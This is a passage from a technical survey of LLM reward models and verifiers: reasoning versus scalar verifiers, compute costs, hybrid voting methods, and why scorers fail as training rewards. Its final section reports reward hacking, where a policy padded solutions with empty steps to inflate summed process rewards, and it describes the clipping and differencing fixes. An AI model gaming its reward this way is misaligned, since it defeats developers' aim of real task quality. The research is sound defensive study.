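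Hu and colleagues' verifier, CE-RM-4B, gives scores from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, because finer scales often produced scores that its written evidence did not support. Averaging several evaluations of the same answer gives a finer score. With four evaluations per answer, the verifier's mean accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 77.4% to 80.2%.

### Does reasoning help with preferences?

Checking a maths solution can reveal a definite error, but it is less obvious that writing out reasons would help predict which of two acceptable answers people prefer. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared the options, starting each from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

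The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions with two answers each. Without any training, the model was 52.3% accurate when it gave a direct verdict, which is close to guessing, and 67.8% accurate when it reasoned first. After training on UltraFeedback, the Bradley–Terry scorer, the direct verdict and the best reasoning verifier all reached between 73% and 74%, so reasoning was no more accurate than a trained scorer on familiar kinds of prompt.

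The differences appeared on RewardBench, which none of the models had trained on. The reasoning verifier got 81.9% and the direct version 78.9%, with the Bradley–Terry scorer below both, so the token format helped here, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' maths experiments. A second set of models, trained on reasoning problems, showed larger differences. On new problems from the training collection, the Bradley–Terry scorer led the reasoning verifier by about 94% to 90.2%. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the scorer did worse than chance, while the direct version got 70.8% and the reasoning verifier 87.2%. Even the untrained model got 76.6% when it reasoned before its verdict.

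An example from Mahan and colleagues suggests how training changed the verifier's reasoning. A user asks for the names of two ocean animals, and one answer gives two while the other gives three in a fuller sentence. The untrained judge chose the longer answer for its detail. The trained verifier also described the shorter answer as lacking detail, but chose it because the user had asked for two.

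How the verifier was trained to reason mattered a great deal. Training it to imitate its own rationales that had reached the right verdict barely improved it. Mahan and colleagues got better results with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the better text in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. They paired rationales that led to the right verdict with rationales that led to the wrong one.

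Mahan and colleagues also told the model which answer had won and had it write a justification. Verifiers trained on these justifications did well on familiar data but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' success with reference solutions. Mahan and colleagues suspected that the justifications were too unlike what the verifier would write on its own. Another likely reason is that a preference label shows only which answer won, and a model can always invent reasons for that, whereas a reference solution shows where the error is.

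Averaging the verdicts of 32 rationales added between 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points.

### A critique followed by a number

A verifier can write as well as score. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) gave one model both kinds of output layer. The model first writes a critique of an answer, and then a scalar head outputs a score based on the prompt, answer and critique.

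Training took three steps. The model first learned to write critiques by imitating those of a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B. It then wrote its own critiques of all the training answers, which replaced the larger model's. Finally, the scalar head was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss to score answers using these self-written critiques, while the model continued training to write critiques. The replacement mattered because a head trained on the larger model's critiques was much less accurate when it had to use the smaller model's.

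On RewardBench, the critique raised accuracy over an ordinary scalar reward model by 4.65 percentage points with 8 billion parameters and 5.84 with 70 billion. The gain was smaller in practical use, when the models picked the best of 16 answers to difficult user requests. A judge compared each chosen answer with a fixed competitor's, and preferred the critique model's choices 1.84 points more often than the ordinary model's at 8 billion parameters and 0.89 points more often at 70 billion. Averaging over several critiques helped by at most 0.7 points, and only on reasoning questions, which was less than in Mahan and colleagues' work.

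This design doesn't require imitating a much stronger model. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* reports gains of 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and LLM judges, using critiques that the model wrote and filtered without extra supervision.

### Training a verifier by reinforcement learning

From 2025, developers increasingly trained generative verifiers with the methods they used to train reasoning models. The verifier is the policy, and for each pair of answers it writes several critiques, each ending in a verdict on which answer is better. A critique gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label for the better answer and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO makes the rewarded critiques more probable. This training requires only the labels, not example critiques.

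DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1 are all verifiers of this type. According to *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-GRM writes its own evaluation rules and a detailed critique, and RM-R1 learns to imitate high-quality reasoning before it starts reinforcement learning.

Liang and colleagues measured what the reinforcement learning adds, using two Qwen3 models that already reasoned well and averaging accuracy over five benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average slightly, from 68.6% to 67.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 70.9% to 70.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised it modestly, to 69.8% and 72.5%.

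More surprisingly, they got better results without any human labels. Their method has the verifier judge each pair several times, combines the majority verdict with its verdicts from earlier rounds, and uses the result as the label. Critiques that resemble the others and agree with that label earn a small bonus. The averages rose to 71.0% and 73.5%. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, so this method can't give the model knowledge it lacks. It probably works by making the model's better judgements more consistent, and Liang and colleagues did find that their verifiers were less affected by the order of the answers.

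### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A verifier rewarded only for its verdict can get full credit for a flawed check, as one of the rationales published by Zhang and colleagues shows. In the problem, John is 28, and 20 years ago he was twice as old as Jim, so Jim is now 24. The solution sets up the wrong equation, 2x − 20 = 28, and concludes that Jim is 44. The verifier rightly rejected the solution, but it marked the wrong equation as correct and found fault only with the last step.

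Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how common such cases are. They took human comparisons of two answers, along with the annotators' written reasons, and used GPT-5 to split those reasons into separate points. A verifier had to list its reasons before giving its verdict. Another model then paired each of the verifier's reasons with at most one human reason, so that a vague remark couldn't count several times. Their score, rationale consistency, is the share of the human reasons that the verifier found.

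In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose the answer that people preferred. o3 noticed that the other answer broke the limit and never named the game, and it found three of the four reasons people gave. o3-mini found none of them. It praised the winner's emoji and the heading that claimed the advertisements were under 100 characters, without checking their length. Across the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The highest rationale consistency among the 19 models tested was only about 0.4.

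Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone made the reasons worse, reducing consistency from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Binghai Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for matching the human reasons, so that a critique needed both, and consistency rose to 0.37. Compared with verdict-only training, this also increased accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the model's verdicts stopped following from its reasoning.

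Rationale consistency is an imperfect measure because a verifier gets no credit for a good reason that the annotators missed, and its written reasons may not have determined its verdict. The improvement on JudgeBench is stronger evidence that better reasons matter, since that benchmark scores only verdicts.

### Where scalar models hold their own

In some recent comparisons, generative verifiers appear far more accurate. For *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters chose the better story continuation in each of 500 pairs. The paper's reasoning verifier, built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry scorer built on the same model. Two commercial models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with them 60.0% and 62.0% of the time.

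The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the generative verifier had also learned from about 1,400 analyses written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and then gone through reinforcement learning, which by itself added 5.2 points. The scorer's 54.1% is hard to distinguish from guessing, since the standard error with 500 pairs is about two points. Scalar models may be unable to judge stories, but it's equally possible that this one needed more or better data.

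Binghai Wang and colleagues compiled figures for RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench tests whether a verifier can spot subtle differences in content without being misled by style. All numbers are percentages.

| Verifier | Kind | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Scalar | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 | 62.5 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | Scalar | 71.8 | 59.2 | 56.6 | 94.3 | 70.5 | 65.0 |
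| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 | 72.5 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 62.5 | 62.6 | 54.4 | 64.4 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| RewardAnything 8B | Trained generative | 76.7 | 90.3 | 75.2 | 90.2 | 83.1 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1 14B | Trained generative | 71.8 | 90.5 | 69.5 | 94.1 | 81.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, rewarded for reasons and verdicts | Trained generative | 74.9 | 95.5 | 84.4 | 93.6 | 87.1 | 82.0 |

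The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model and the smaller RM-R1 score the same on chat and almost the same on safety, but RM-R1 scores 31 points higher on maths. Reasoning helps most on problems that need to be worked out. Scalar models also do well against judges not trained for the task. On JudgeBench, both Skywork models beat GPT-4o, and the larger one matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet. RewardAnything does well on RM-Bench, but on JudgeBench it is no better than the scalar model of the same size.

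The gap may be exaggerated because the Skywork models date from 2024, whereas this version of RM-R1 builds on a model that had already learned long mathematical reasoning. A scalar head on that same model would be a fairer comparison. Safety results also vary. In Mahan and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning verifier scored 91.0% on RewardBench's safety questions and the best discriminative verifier scored 81.8%, so the Skywork models' strength on safety probably comes more from their training data than from their discriminative design.

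Hu and colleagues report that CE-RM-4B scores 74.6% on RewardBench 2, or 76.3% when it averages four evaluations, compared with 75.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They list no scalar models for that benchmark, so the results show how accurate a small generative verifier can be, but not whether it is more accurate than a scalar model.

### Reasoning only when uncertain

If a quick judgement is good enough in many cases, a verifier could reason at length only in the others. In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to identify those cases. Their model first produces several short answers to the same prompt. If at least 80% agree, it returns the common answer. Otherwise it writes several longer chains of reasoning, and a small discriminative scorer picks the best one. About 58% of their benchmark samples passed the agreement test and needed no long reasoning.

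The 7-billion-parameter version of Xue and colleagues' model and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork scorer both scored 70.1% on RM-Bench. Skywork did better on the easy cases (89.0% to 79.5%) and the normal ones (74.7% to 71.3%). On the hard cases, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, Skywork scored 46.6%, which is below chance, while Xue and colleagues' model scored 59.5%. Larger versions of their model clearly outscored Skywork overall, with the 14-billion-parameter version reaching 76.4%.

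Agreement among quick answers is an imperfect signal of when to stop. If the answers share a misreading, such as overlooking the word "each", they will agree, and the model will skip the reasoning that might have caught the mistake.

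## Which kind gives better answers for the same compute at test time?

Reasoning verifiers are often more accurate than discriminative ones, especially on problems that need to be worked out, but they use much more compute to check each answer. At test time, the policy could instead use that compute to generate more answers. A fair comparison therefore gives every method the same total compute for generating and checking answers.

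### What a check costs

Researchers usually measure compute in FLOPs, the arithmetic operations a model performs. A model with P parameters performs roughly 2P FLOPs for every token it reads or writes. A discriminative verifier reads each of the N candidates once. A reasoning verifier also writes M rationales for each candidate, or N × M in all, and a rationale can be longer than the solution it checks.

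Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, used a simple formula for the case where the policy and the verifier are the same size:

cost = N × (1 + λM)

One unit of compute is the amount needed to generate one solution, and λ is the length of a rationale relative to a solution. With λ = 2 and 32 rationales per solution, generating and verifying each candidate takes 65 units, so eight candidates take 520. Self-consistency could sample 520 solutions with the same compute.

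Writing text also takes a model longer than reading it, even for the same number of FLOPs, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished solution at once but has to write a rationale one token at a time.

### Voting against written checks

Singhi and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to write up to 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. They fine-tuned a copy of the same model on checks that GPT-4o had written, and used this verifier for best-of-N selection, averaging its scores over up to 32 rationales per solution. The verifier needed 8 times as much total compute to match self-consistency, although it used only a quarter as many solutions. It needed 128 times as much compute to beat self-consistency's best result by 3.8%.

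Self-consistency stopped improving at about 128 solutions. By then the most common answer is usually clear, and more samples rarely change it. The verifier eventually gives better answers because it still benefits from more compute past that point.

Other models showed the same pattern, with very different multiples. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Policy and verifier | Problems | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting's best | Compute for that gain |
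|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to verify | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to verify | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned to verify | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA | Not reported | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

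Verification helped most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, the Llama verifier's relative improvement over voting reached 30%. Unlike voting, a verifier can pick a correct answer that is rare among the samples. Better verifiers also need less compute. The fine-tuned Llama verifier used up to 16 times less compute to reach the same accuracy as one that was only prompted.

Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget C between generating solutions and checking them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of rationales per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, the best split would have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many rationales for each. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B, so for all three models the number of solutions should grow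 faster.

These experiments may underestimate generative verifiers because the verifier chose by best-of-N, which ignores how many solutions agree on an answer, and because each model checked its own solutions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 21 models as verifiers and found that recent reasoning models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek added very little when they checked their own solutions, and most when they checked solutions from another model family. The paper suggests that checking their own solutions adds little because these models already check their work while solving. Singhi and colleagues did not test a discriminative verifier, so their results show when to prefer voting to written checks, but not which kind of verifier to use.

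### Combining scores with votes

A system can use both the verifier's scores and the agreement among solutions. Weighted self-consistency adds up the scores of all the solutions that end in the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Pessimistic verification, which Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, introduced, takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty if few solutions support it. With one score per solution, the formula is:

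value of answer a = average score of a − α × ln N / (n_a + 1)

Here n_a is the number of candidate solutions whose final answer is a, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the invented example below, eight candidates give three different answers, and α is 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score | Average score | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 5 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
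| B | 0.9, 0.8 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

Self-consistency picks A, which has the most votes. Best-of-N picks C, which has the highest single score. Both hybrid methods pick B. Since ln 8 is 2.08, the penalty is 0.5 × 2.08 / 3 = 0.35 for B and 0.5 × 2.08 / 2 = 0.52 for C, and this difference of 0.17 is larger than C's lead in average score. In effect, the hybrids give more weight to two high scores for the same answer than to one slightly higher score.

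In this example, pessimistic verification picks C if α is below about 0.29 and A if α is above about 1.76. When α is zero, the method returns the answer with the best average, and when α is very large, it becomes ordinary voting.

In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) give a justification for weighting votes by scores. If each score is the true probability that the solution is correct, an answer's total score estimates how often the policy reaches that answer through a correct solution. This is a form of importance sampling, a statistical method that reweights samples from one distribution to learn about another. Here the samples come from everything the policy writes, and the scores reweight them to represent only its correct solutions.

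The justification depends on the scores having a meaningful scale. Adding 0.5 to all eight scores leaves the ranking of individual solutions unchanged, but the totals become 3.7 for A, 2.7 for B and 1.45 for C, so weighted self-consistency now picks A. Weighted self-consistency is therefore riskier than best-of-N when the scores come from a Bradley–Terry scorer, because they have no fixed zero. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect pessimistic verification, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving α, and in this example would switch the choice from B to C.

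### A small scorer against a large reasoning verifier

In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared these methods directly. They started with 32,000 maths problems, collected a solution to each from ten models, and used a program to grade the final answers. After dropping problems where all ten solutions were right or all ten were wrong, they trained on 11,420 groups of solutions.

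They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and replaced its last layer with a small head that outputs a single score. They then trained this verifier for one pass through the data, using the same pairwise Bradley–Terry loss as Li and Zhu. A second term in the loss penalised large scores to keep the scores centred near zero.

The verifier read only the final write-up of each solution, not the long reasoning before it. Including the reasoning made every selection method worse. Li and Zhu saw something similar in their hidden-state verifier. With Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode, using only the hidden states from after the reasoning made the verifier much better at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones but hardly changed its best-of-8 accuracy.

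A 32-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family wrote the candidates. The table shows accuracy in percent with 32 candidates per problem.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Self-consistency | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted self-consistency | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
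| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

On its own, the discriminative verifier did worse than self-consistency (simple majority voting) on all three maths sets. As in Cobbe and colleagues' tests, best-of-N could pick wrong solutions that had very high scores. Combining the same scores with voting beat self-consistency on every set, even on science questions unlike the verifier's training data.

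The improvements are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a 2.5-point lead amounts to less than one problem. Montgomery and colleagues report error margins of about half a point, but these reflect only the random choice of 32 candidates from a stored pool, not the choice of problems. The stronger evidence is that both hybrids beat voting on all four sets, which together contain 596 questions.

Montgomery and colleagues then compared their verifier with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning verifier, also using pessimistic verification. These are the average costs for 32 candidates on an AIME 2025 problem, with times for a single H100, a data-centre GPU:

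| Task | FLOPs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 32 candidates | 2.0 × 10^16 | 1,434 seconds |
| Scoring them with the discriminative verifier | 4.1 × 10^14 | 1.66 seconds |
| Checking each once with Heimdall | 3.1 × 10^16 | Not reported |
| Checking each twice with Heimdall | About 6.2 × 10^16 | 3,424 seconds |

The discriminative verifier added 2% to the FLOPs used to write the candidates, while a single round of Heimdall's checks more than doubled the total. Heimdall used 76 times as much compute as the discriminative verifier, but it has about 21 times as many parameters, so writing a rationale instead of just reading the solution accounts for a factor of only about 3.6. By this rough arithmetic, a 32-billion-parameter discriminative verifier would add over 40% to the compute used to write the candidates, and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning verifier would add about 7%. Montgomery and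 colleagues tested neither, so their results can't show how much of the small scorer's advantage over the large reasoning model comes from being discriminative and how much from being smaller.

The difference in time is harder to attribute to model size. With two checks per candidate, Heimdall used about 150 times as many FLOPs as the discriminative verifier but took about 2,000 times as long, largely because it generates its rationales one token at a time.

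With one check per candidate, Heimdall did worse than the hybrid discriminative methods at every pool size up to 128. Heimdall worked best with two checks per candidate, and it then did better than those methods above about 2.2 × 10^16 FLOPs, or 22.5 minutes per problem. Based on the compute figures above, that many FLOPs is enough for about 34 candidates with discriminative scores, or eight or nine candidates that Heimdall has checked twice.

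Montgomery and colleagues report the largest advantage for discriminative verification, 15.3 points, at a budget of 13.8 minutes. According to their timings, Heimdall had time for only about two candidates at that budget. At 15.7 minutes, enough for four, the advantage was 2.8 points. A GPU takes about as long to write four solutions in parallel as to write one, so a strict time limit especially disadvantages a method that must generate rationales after the solutions.

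### What a larger budget buys

Shi and Jin at ByteDance trained the verifier Heimdall by reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched the labels. They removed problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, because the verifier could otherwise learn to judge how hard a problem is instead of checking the solution. Training raised its accuracy on solutions to AIME 2024 problems from 62.5% to 94.5%, and a majority vote over many checks of the same solution raised it to 97.5%. They also used the AIME 2024 problems to choose the final version of the model. On AIME 2025, which they did not use for that choice, repeated checks reached about 96%.

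The same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Montgomery and colleagues used solved 54.2% of AIME 2025 problems with one attempt at each, and voting levelled off at 70%. Pessimistic verification with Heimdall reached 70.0% with 16 times the compute of a single attempt, and 83.3% with 256 solutions per problem and 64 checks of each solution. That is 16,384 checks per problem, but no amount of voting would have reached 83.3%. On four problems, only one of the 256 solutions was correct. Heimdall identified it on one problem and missed it on the other three, which all needed spatial reasoning.

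Shi and Jin set α to 0.1, which gives the verifier's scores more influence than the 0.5 used by Montgomery and colleagues. With α at 0.1, the method would choose C in the eight-candidate example. A lower α makes sense for a more reliable verifier. Shi and Jin's formula also counts each check as a separate observation, so the penalty shrinks when the verifier checks the same solutions more often.

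Agreement among solutions still helped this much stronger verifier. Grouping solutions by answer worked better than picking the solution with the best average verdict, especially when each solution had few checks or the pool was very large. *OPV* (2025) reports a similar result for another generative verifier with eight solutions from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Accuracy was 92.3% for one solution, 93.3% for voting, 95.1% for best-of-8 and 96.7% for voting weighted by the verifier. At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 96.7% of the problems, so a better verifier could not have raised accuracy further. These comparisons use the same number of solutions, though, not the same compute.

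### Tests from 2026

Newer models have not clearly changed the result for small budgets. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a system that rewrites a solution as a series of justified steps and asks language-model judges to check each one. The system answers only if every step passes. Qwen3-14B wrote and judged the solutions, and gpt-oss-20b rewrote them.

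On 100 GPQA questions, the system wrote as many tokens per question as eight or nine ordinary solutions, so it was compared with voting among eight solutions, which gave an answer only when enough of them agreed. Both methods answered 35% of the time, and the system was right in 87.6% of those cases, compared with 82.9% for voting. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −8.2 to +18.5 points, too wide to show which method was better. Voting with 30 solutions, which used about 1.6 times as many tokens in total, answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right.

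The comparison also depends heavily on which tokens are counted. Counting the tokens the system reads as well as those it writes would raise the matching number of solutions from 8 to 19. The system was also fragile, as 52 of 88 completed cases in a separate run with a weaker configuration failed before reaching a judge. A simpler reasoning verifier might therefore do better for the same compute.

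Extra checks also help less when they make the same mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used stored Llama-3.1-70B solutions that eight LLM judges had graded. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one changed accuracy on 500 MATH problems by no more than 0.3 points, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, the majority vote added 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64.

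Iyengar also adapted Singhi and colleagues' rule for dividing a compute budget. The adapted rule came within 0.05 points of the best available split on MATH but fell 1.2 points short on GPQA. Iyengar's own method chooses the split after measuring the policy and verifier on a small set of labelled problems. The solutions come from older models, but the finding that one rule doesn't suit every task probably still holds, since it follows from differences in the verifiers' errors.

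Whether a verifier beats voting also depends on how often the policy is right. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a verifier on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. The verifier reduced selection errors to 3.1%, from 24.7% with voting. On GSM8K problems where most samples were already correct, voting chose correctly 99.7% of the time and the verifier only 92.7%. A verifier that overrules the majority has to be right more often than the majority, which becomes harder as policies improve.

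Verifiers also help with very small pools of solutions, because voting cannot choose between two solutions that disagree. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), a small verifier that reuses the policy's stored computation raised accuracy on MATH from 70.0% to 72.7% with two solutions. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reported gains of more than eight points over voting with two samples. Training data from the same domain improved its verifiers by 10 to 11 points, while increasing their size from 7 to 32 billion parameters added about four. A small verifier with suitable training may therefore be a better use of compute than a large one.

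A large verifier might also be more useful as the policy. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of video question answering, recommends asking the verifier to answer each question without seeing the candidates. If it does as well alone as when choosing among them, the candidates aren't improving its answers.

None of these 2026 tests repeats Montgomery and colleagues' comparison of voting, a discriminative verifier and a reasoning verifier at equal compute. The compute budget at which reasoning verifiers start to outperform the other two methods could be quite different for current models.

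### When answers can't be put to a vote

Like self-consistency, both hybrid methods need final answers that software can match, and two proofs, programs or essays are almost never identical. If every candidate counts as a separate answer, each answer's total score is the score of a single candidate, and the pessimistic penalty is the same for all of them. Both methods then choose the same candidate as best-of-N.

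This removes the main safeguard for a weak discriminative verifier. In Montgomery and colleagues' AIME 2025 results, accuracy would fall from 69.1% to 60.8%, still well above the 51.9% for a single solution. It also removes the alternative to both kinds of verifier that uses the least compute. Extra samples are useless without a way to choose among them, so there is no longer a case for spending the whole budget on solutions.

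Voting can also fail when answers are easy to compare but several are correct. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) tested 126 problems about cause and effect, many of which had more than one valid answer, and used a program to check the candidate answers. For the trained policies, voting stopped improving after 16 samples, while selection with the program kept improving.

For proofs, the evidence favours written checks, but there is little evidence about how much compute they need. Heimdall correctly judged nine of ten olympiad proofs despite training only on problems with final answers, but ten proofs are too few for a reliable estimate, and eight of the proofs were wrong. Taking a majority vote over repeated checks helps very little with proofs, because most checks may miss the same subtle error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) instead rejects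 a proof if any check finds an error. This method is different from Shi and Jin's, despite the name.

Checking hundreds of proofs in this way takes a lot of compute, and so does comparing every pair, but a knockout tournament among 100 proofs takes only 99 comparisons. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) uses a tournament to reduce the pool, then has an LLM judge assess the remaining proofs individually.

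With code, a system can run tests, but it may also need a model to judge whether a change is correct. Iyengar studied such a verifier on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that an AI agent must fix. With only one attempt per issue, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no other fix to submit. Iyengar's method therefore used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

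Essays and reports may be partly right, so a single score for the whole text can be unreliable. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks individual claims that appear in several candidate answers to questions about medical images. One check can then support some candidates and count against others, so the compute it uses is shared across the pool. The method helped only when the checks were reliable and addressed a claim on which the leading candidates disagreed.

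For general requests, a written critique has to improve the choice of answer enough to justify the extra compute, without help from voting. In Ankner and colleagues' best-of-16 test, critiques gained less than two points over an ordinary scalar reward model. A developer could instead use that compute to generate more answers for the scalar model to score, but this is only worthwhile if the model's highest scores remain reliable as the number of answers grows.

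## Why can a scorer that picks good answers fail as a training reward?

A scorer that selects good answers can fail as a training reward for four reasons. First, its score may only repeat what a check against the reference answer already shows. Second, training may push much harder towards high scores than selection does. The more answers best-of-N draws, the more likely it is to return one that the scorer overrates, and reinforcement learning raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Third, the policy may start to write answers unlike those the scorer learned from. Fourth, the scores may separate the policy's answers too little, or in the wrong places, for the policy to learn from them.

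### What a learned score adds to a known answer

An outcome scorer's estimate of correctness is valuable at test time, when there is no reference answer. In training, a program can often compare the answer with the reference directly, and where the scorer disagrees with the program, the scorer is usually wrong. (Programs make mistakes too, which the next section covers.)

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Jiaxuan Gao, Shusheng Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether learned scores still help when the answer is known. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with PPO on maths problems. The basic reward came from checking the final answer, and they added a score from either an outcome scorer or a process scorer. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH when the policy always takes the most probable token and when it samples.

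| Reward | Most probable token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correctness check | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Check + outcome scorer | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Check + process scorer, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Check + normalised process scorer, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Check + normalised process scorer, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Check + process scorer, clipped | 30.30 | 28.40 |
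| Check + process scorer, differenced | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Check + process scorer, clipped and differenced | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The outcome scorer made no difference when the policy was already getting a correctness reward. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues suggest that the scorer added no information beyond that reward.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment gave the scorer little influence. A correct answer earned 5 points and the learned score could add at most 1, so the scorer could change the order only among right solutions or among wrong ones. This evidently did not help train the policy.

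An outcome scorer can still improve a policy when it is the only source of reward, as it did in the Math-Shepherd experiments. Having a reference answer is what makes the scorer redundant, so this problem doesn't occur on tasks without one.

### Rewards for empty steps

A process scorer should add more, because checking the final answer doesn't show which steps were good. But when the policy was trained with the process scorer's rewards, its accuracy fell to 11.16% after one epoch (one pass through the training problems), less than half its accuracy before training.

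The policy had learned to write many short, empty steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", which the scorer gave 0.98, then "Find known numbers" (0.97), "Establish formula" (0.96), "Plug numbers into formula" (0.94) and "Solve" (0.93). It then wrote steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. Those scored much lower, but every score was positive, and the rewards for the whole solution added up to 146.42. A correct answer was worth 5 points, so the five quoted steps earned nearly as much as solving the problem.

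The scorer's high scores for the early steps were hardly mistakes by the standard it had learned. It was trained on hard labels like Math-Shepherd's, which show only whether a solution can still succeed after a step, and an empty step leaves that possible. The problem was that the step scores were added up, which let extra steps raise the total. Developers who use a process scorer for selection usually multiply the step scores or take the lowest, and extra steps can't increase either result, so this trick might not have worked on the same scorer at test time.

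This is an example of reward hacking. Let R be the reward used in training and G the quality the developer wants. A policy hacks the reward when training raises its average R by exploiting errors in R, while its average G stalls or falls.

Reward hacking can start by chance, without the policy understanding the scorer. The policy happens to write a few answers of a type that the scorer overrates. Those answers get positive advantages, so training makes that type more probable. The policy then writes more of them, which are rewarded in turn. Systematic errors like this do much more damage than unsystematic ones because they push the policy in the same direction every time. If a scorer instead overrates one answer and underrates a similar one, the two updates largely cancel out.

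Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues repaired the reward in two ways. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward for a step = min(score − η, 0)

With η at 0.9, for example, a step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.12 gets -0.78. Since no step can get a positive reward, padding the solution with extra steps doesn't increase the total.

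Differencing rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets zero because the correctness check already covers it. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. These add up to 0.9, the first step's score, and the total would still be 0.9 if the policy inserted a hundred steps after the first. PPO evaluates a step by the total reward from that step onward, which with differencing is the step's own score plus the reward for correctness.

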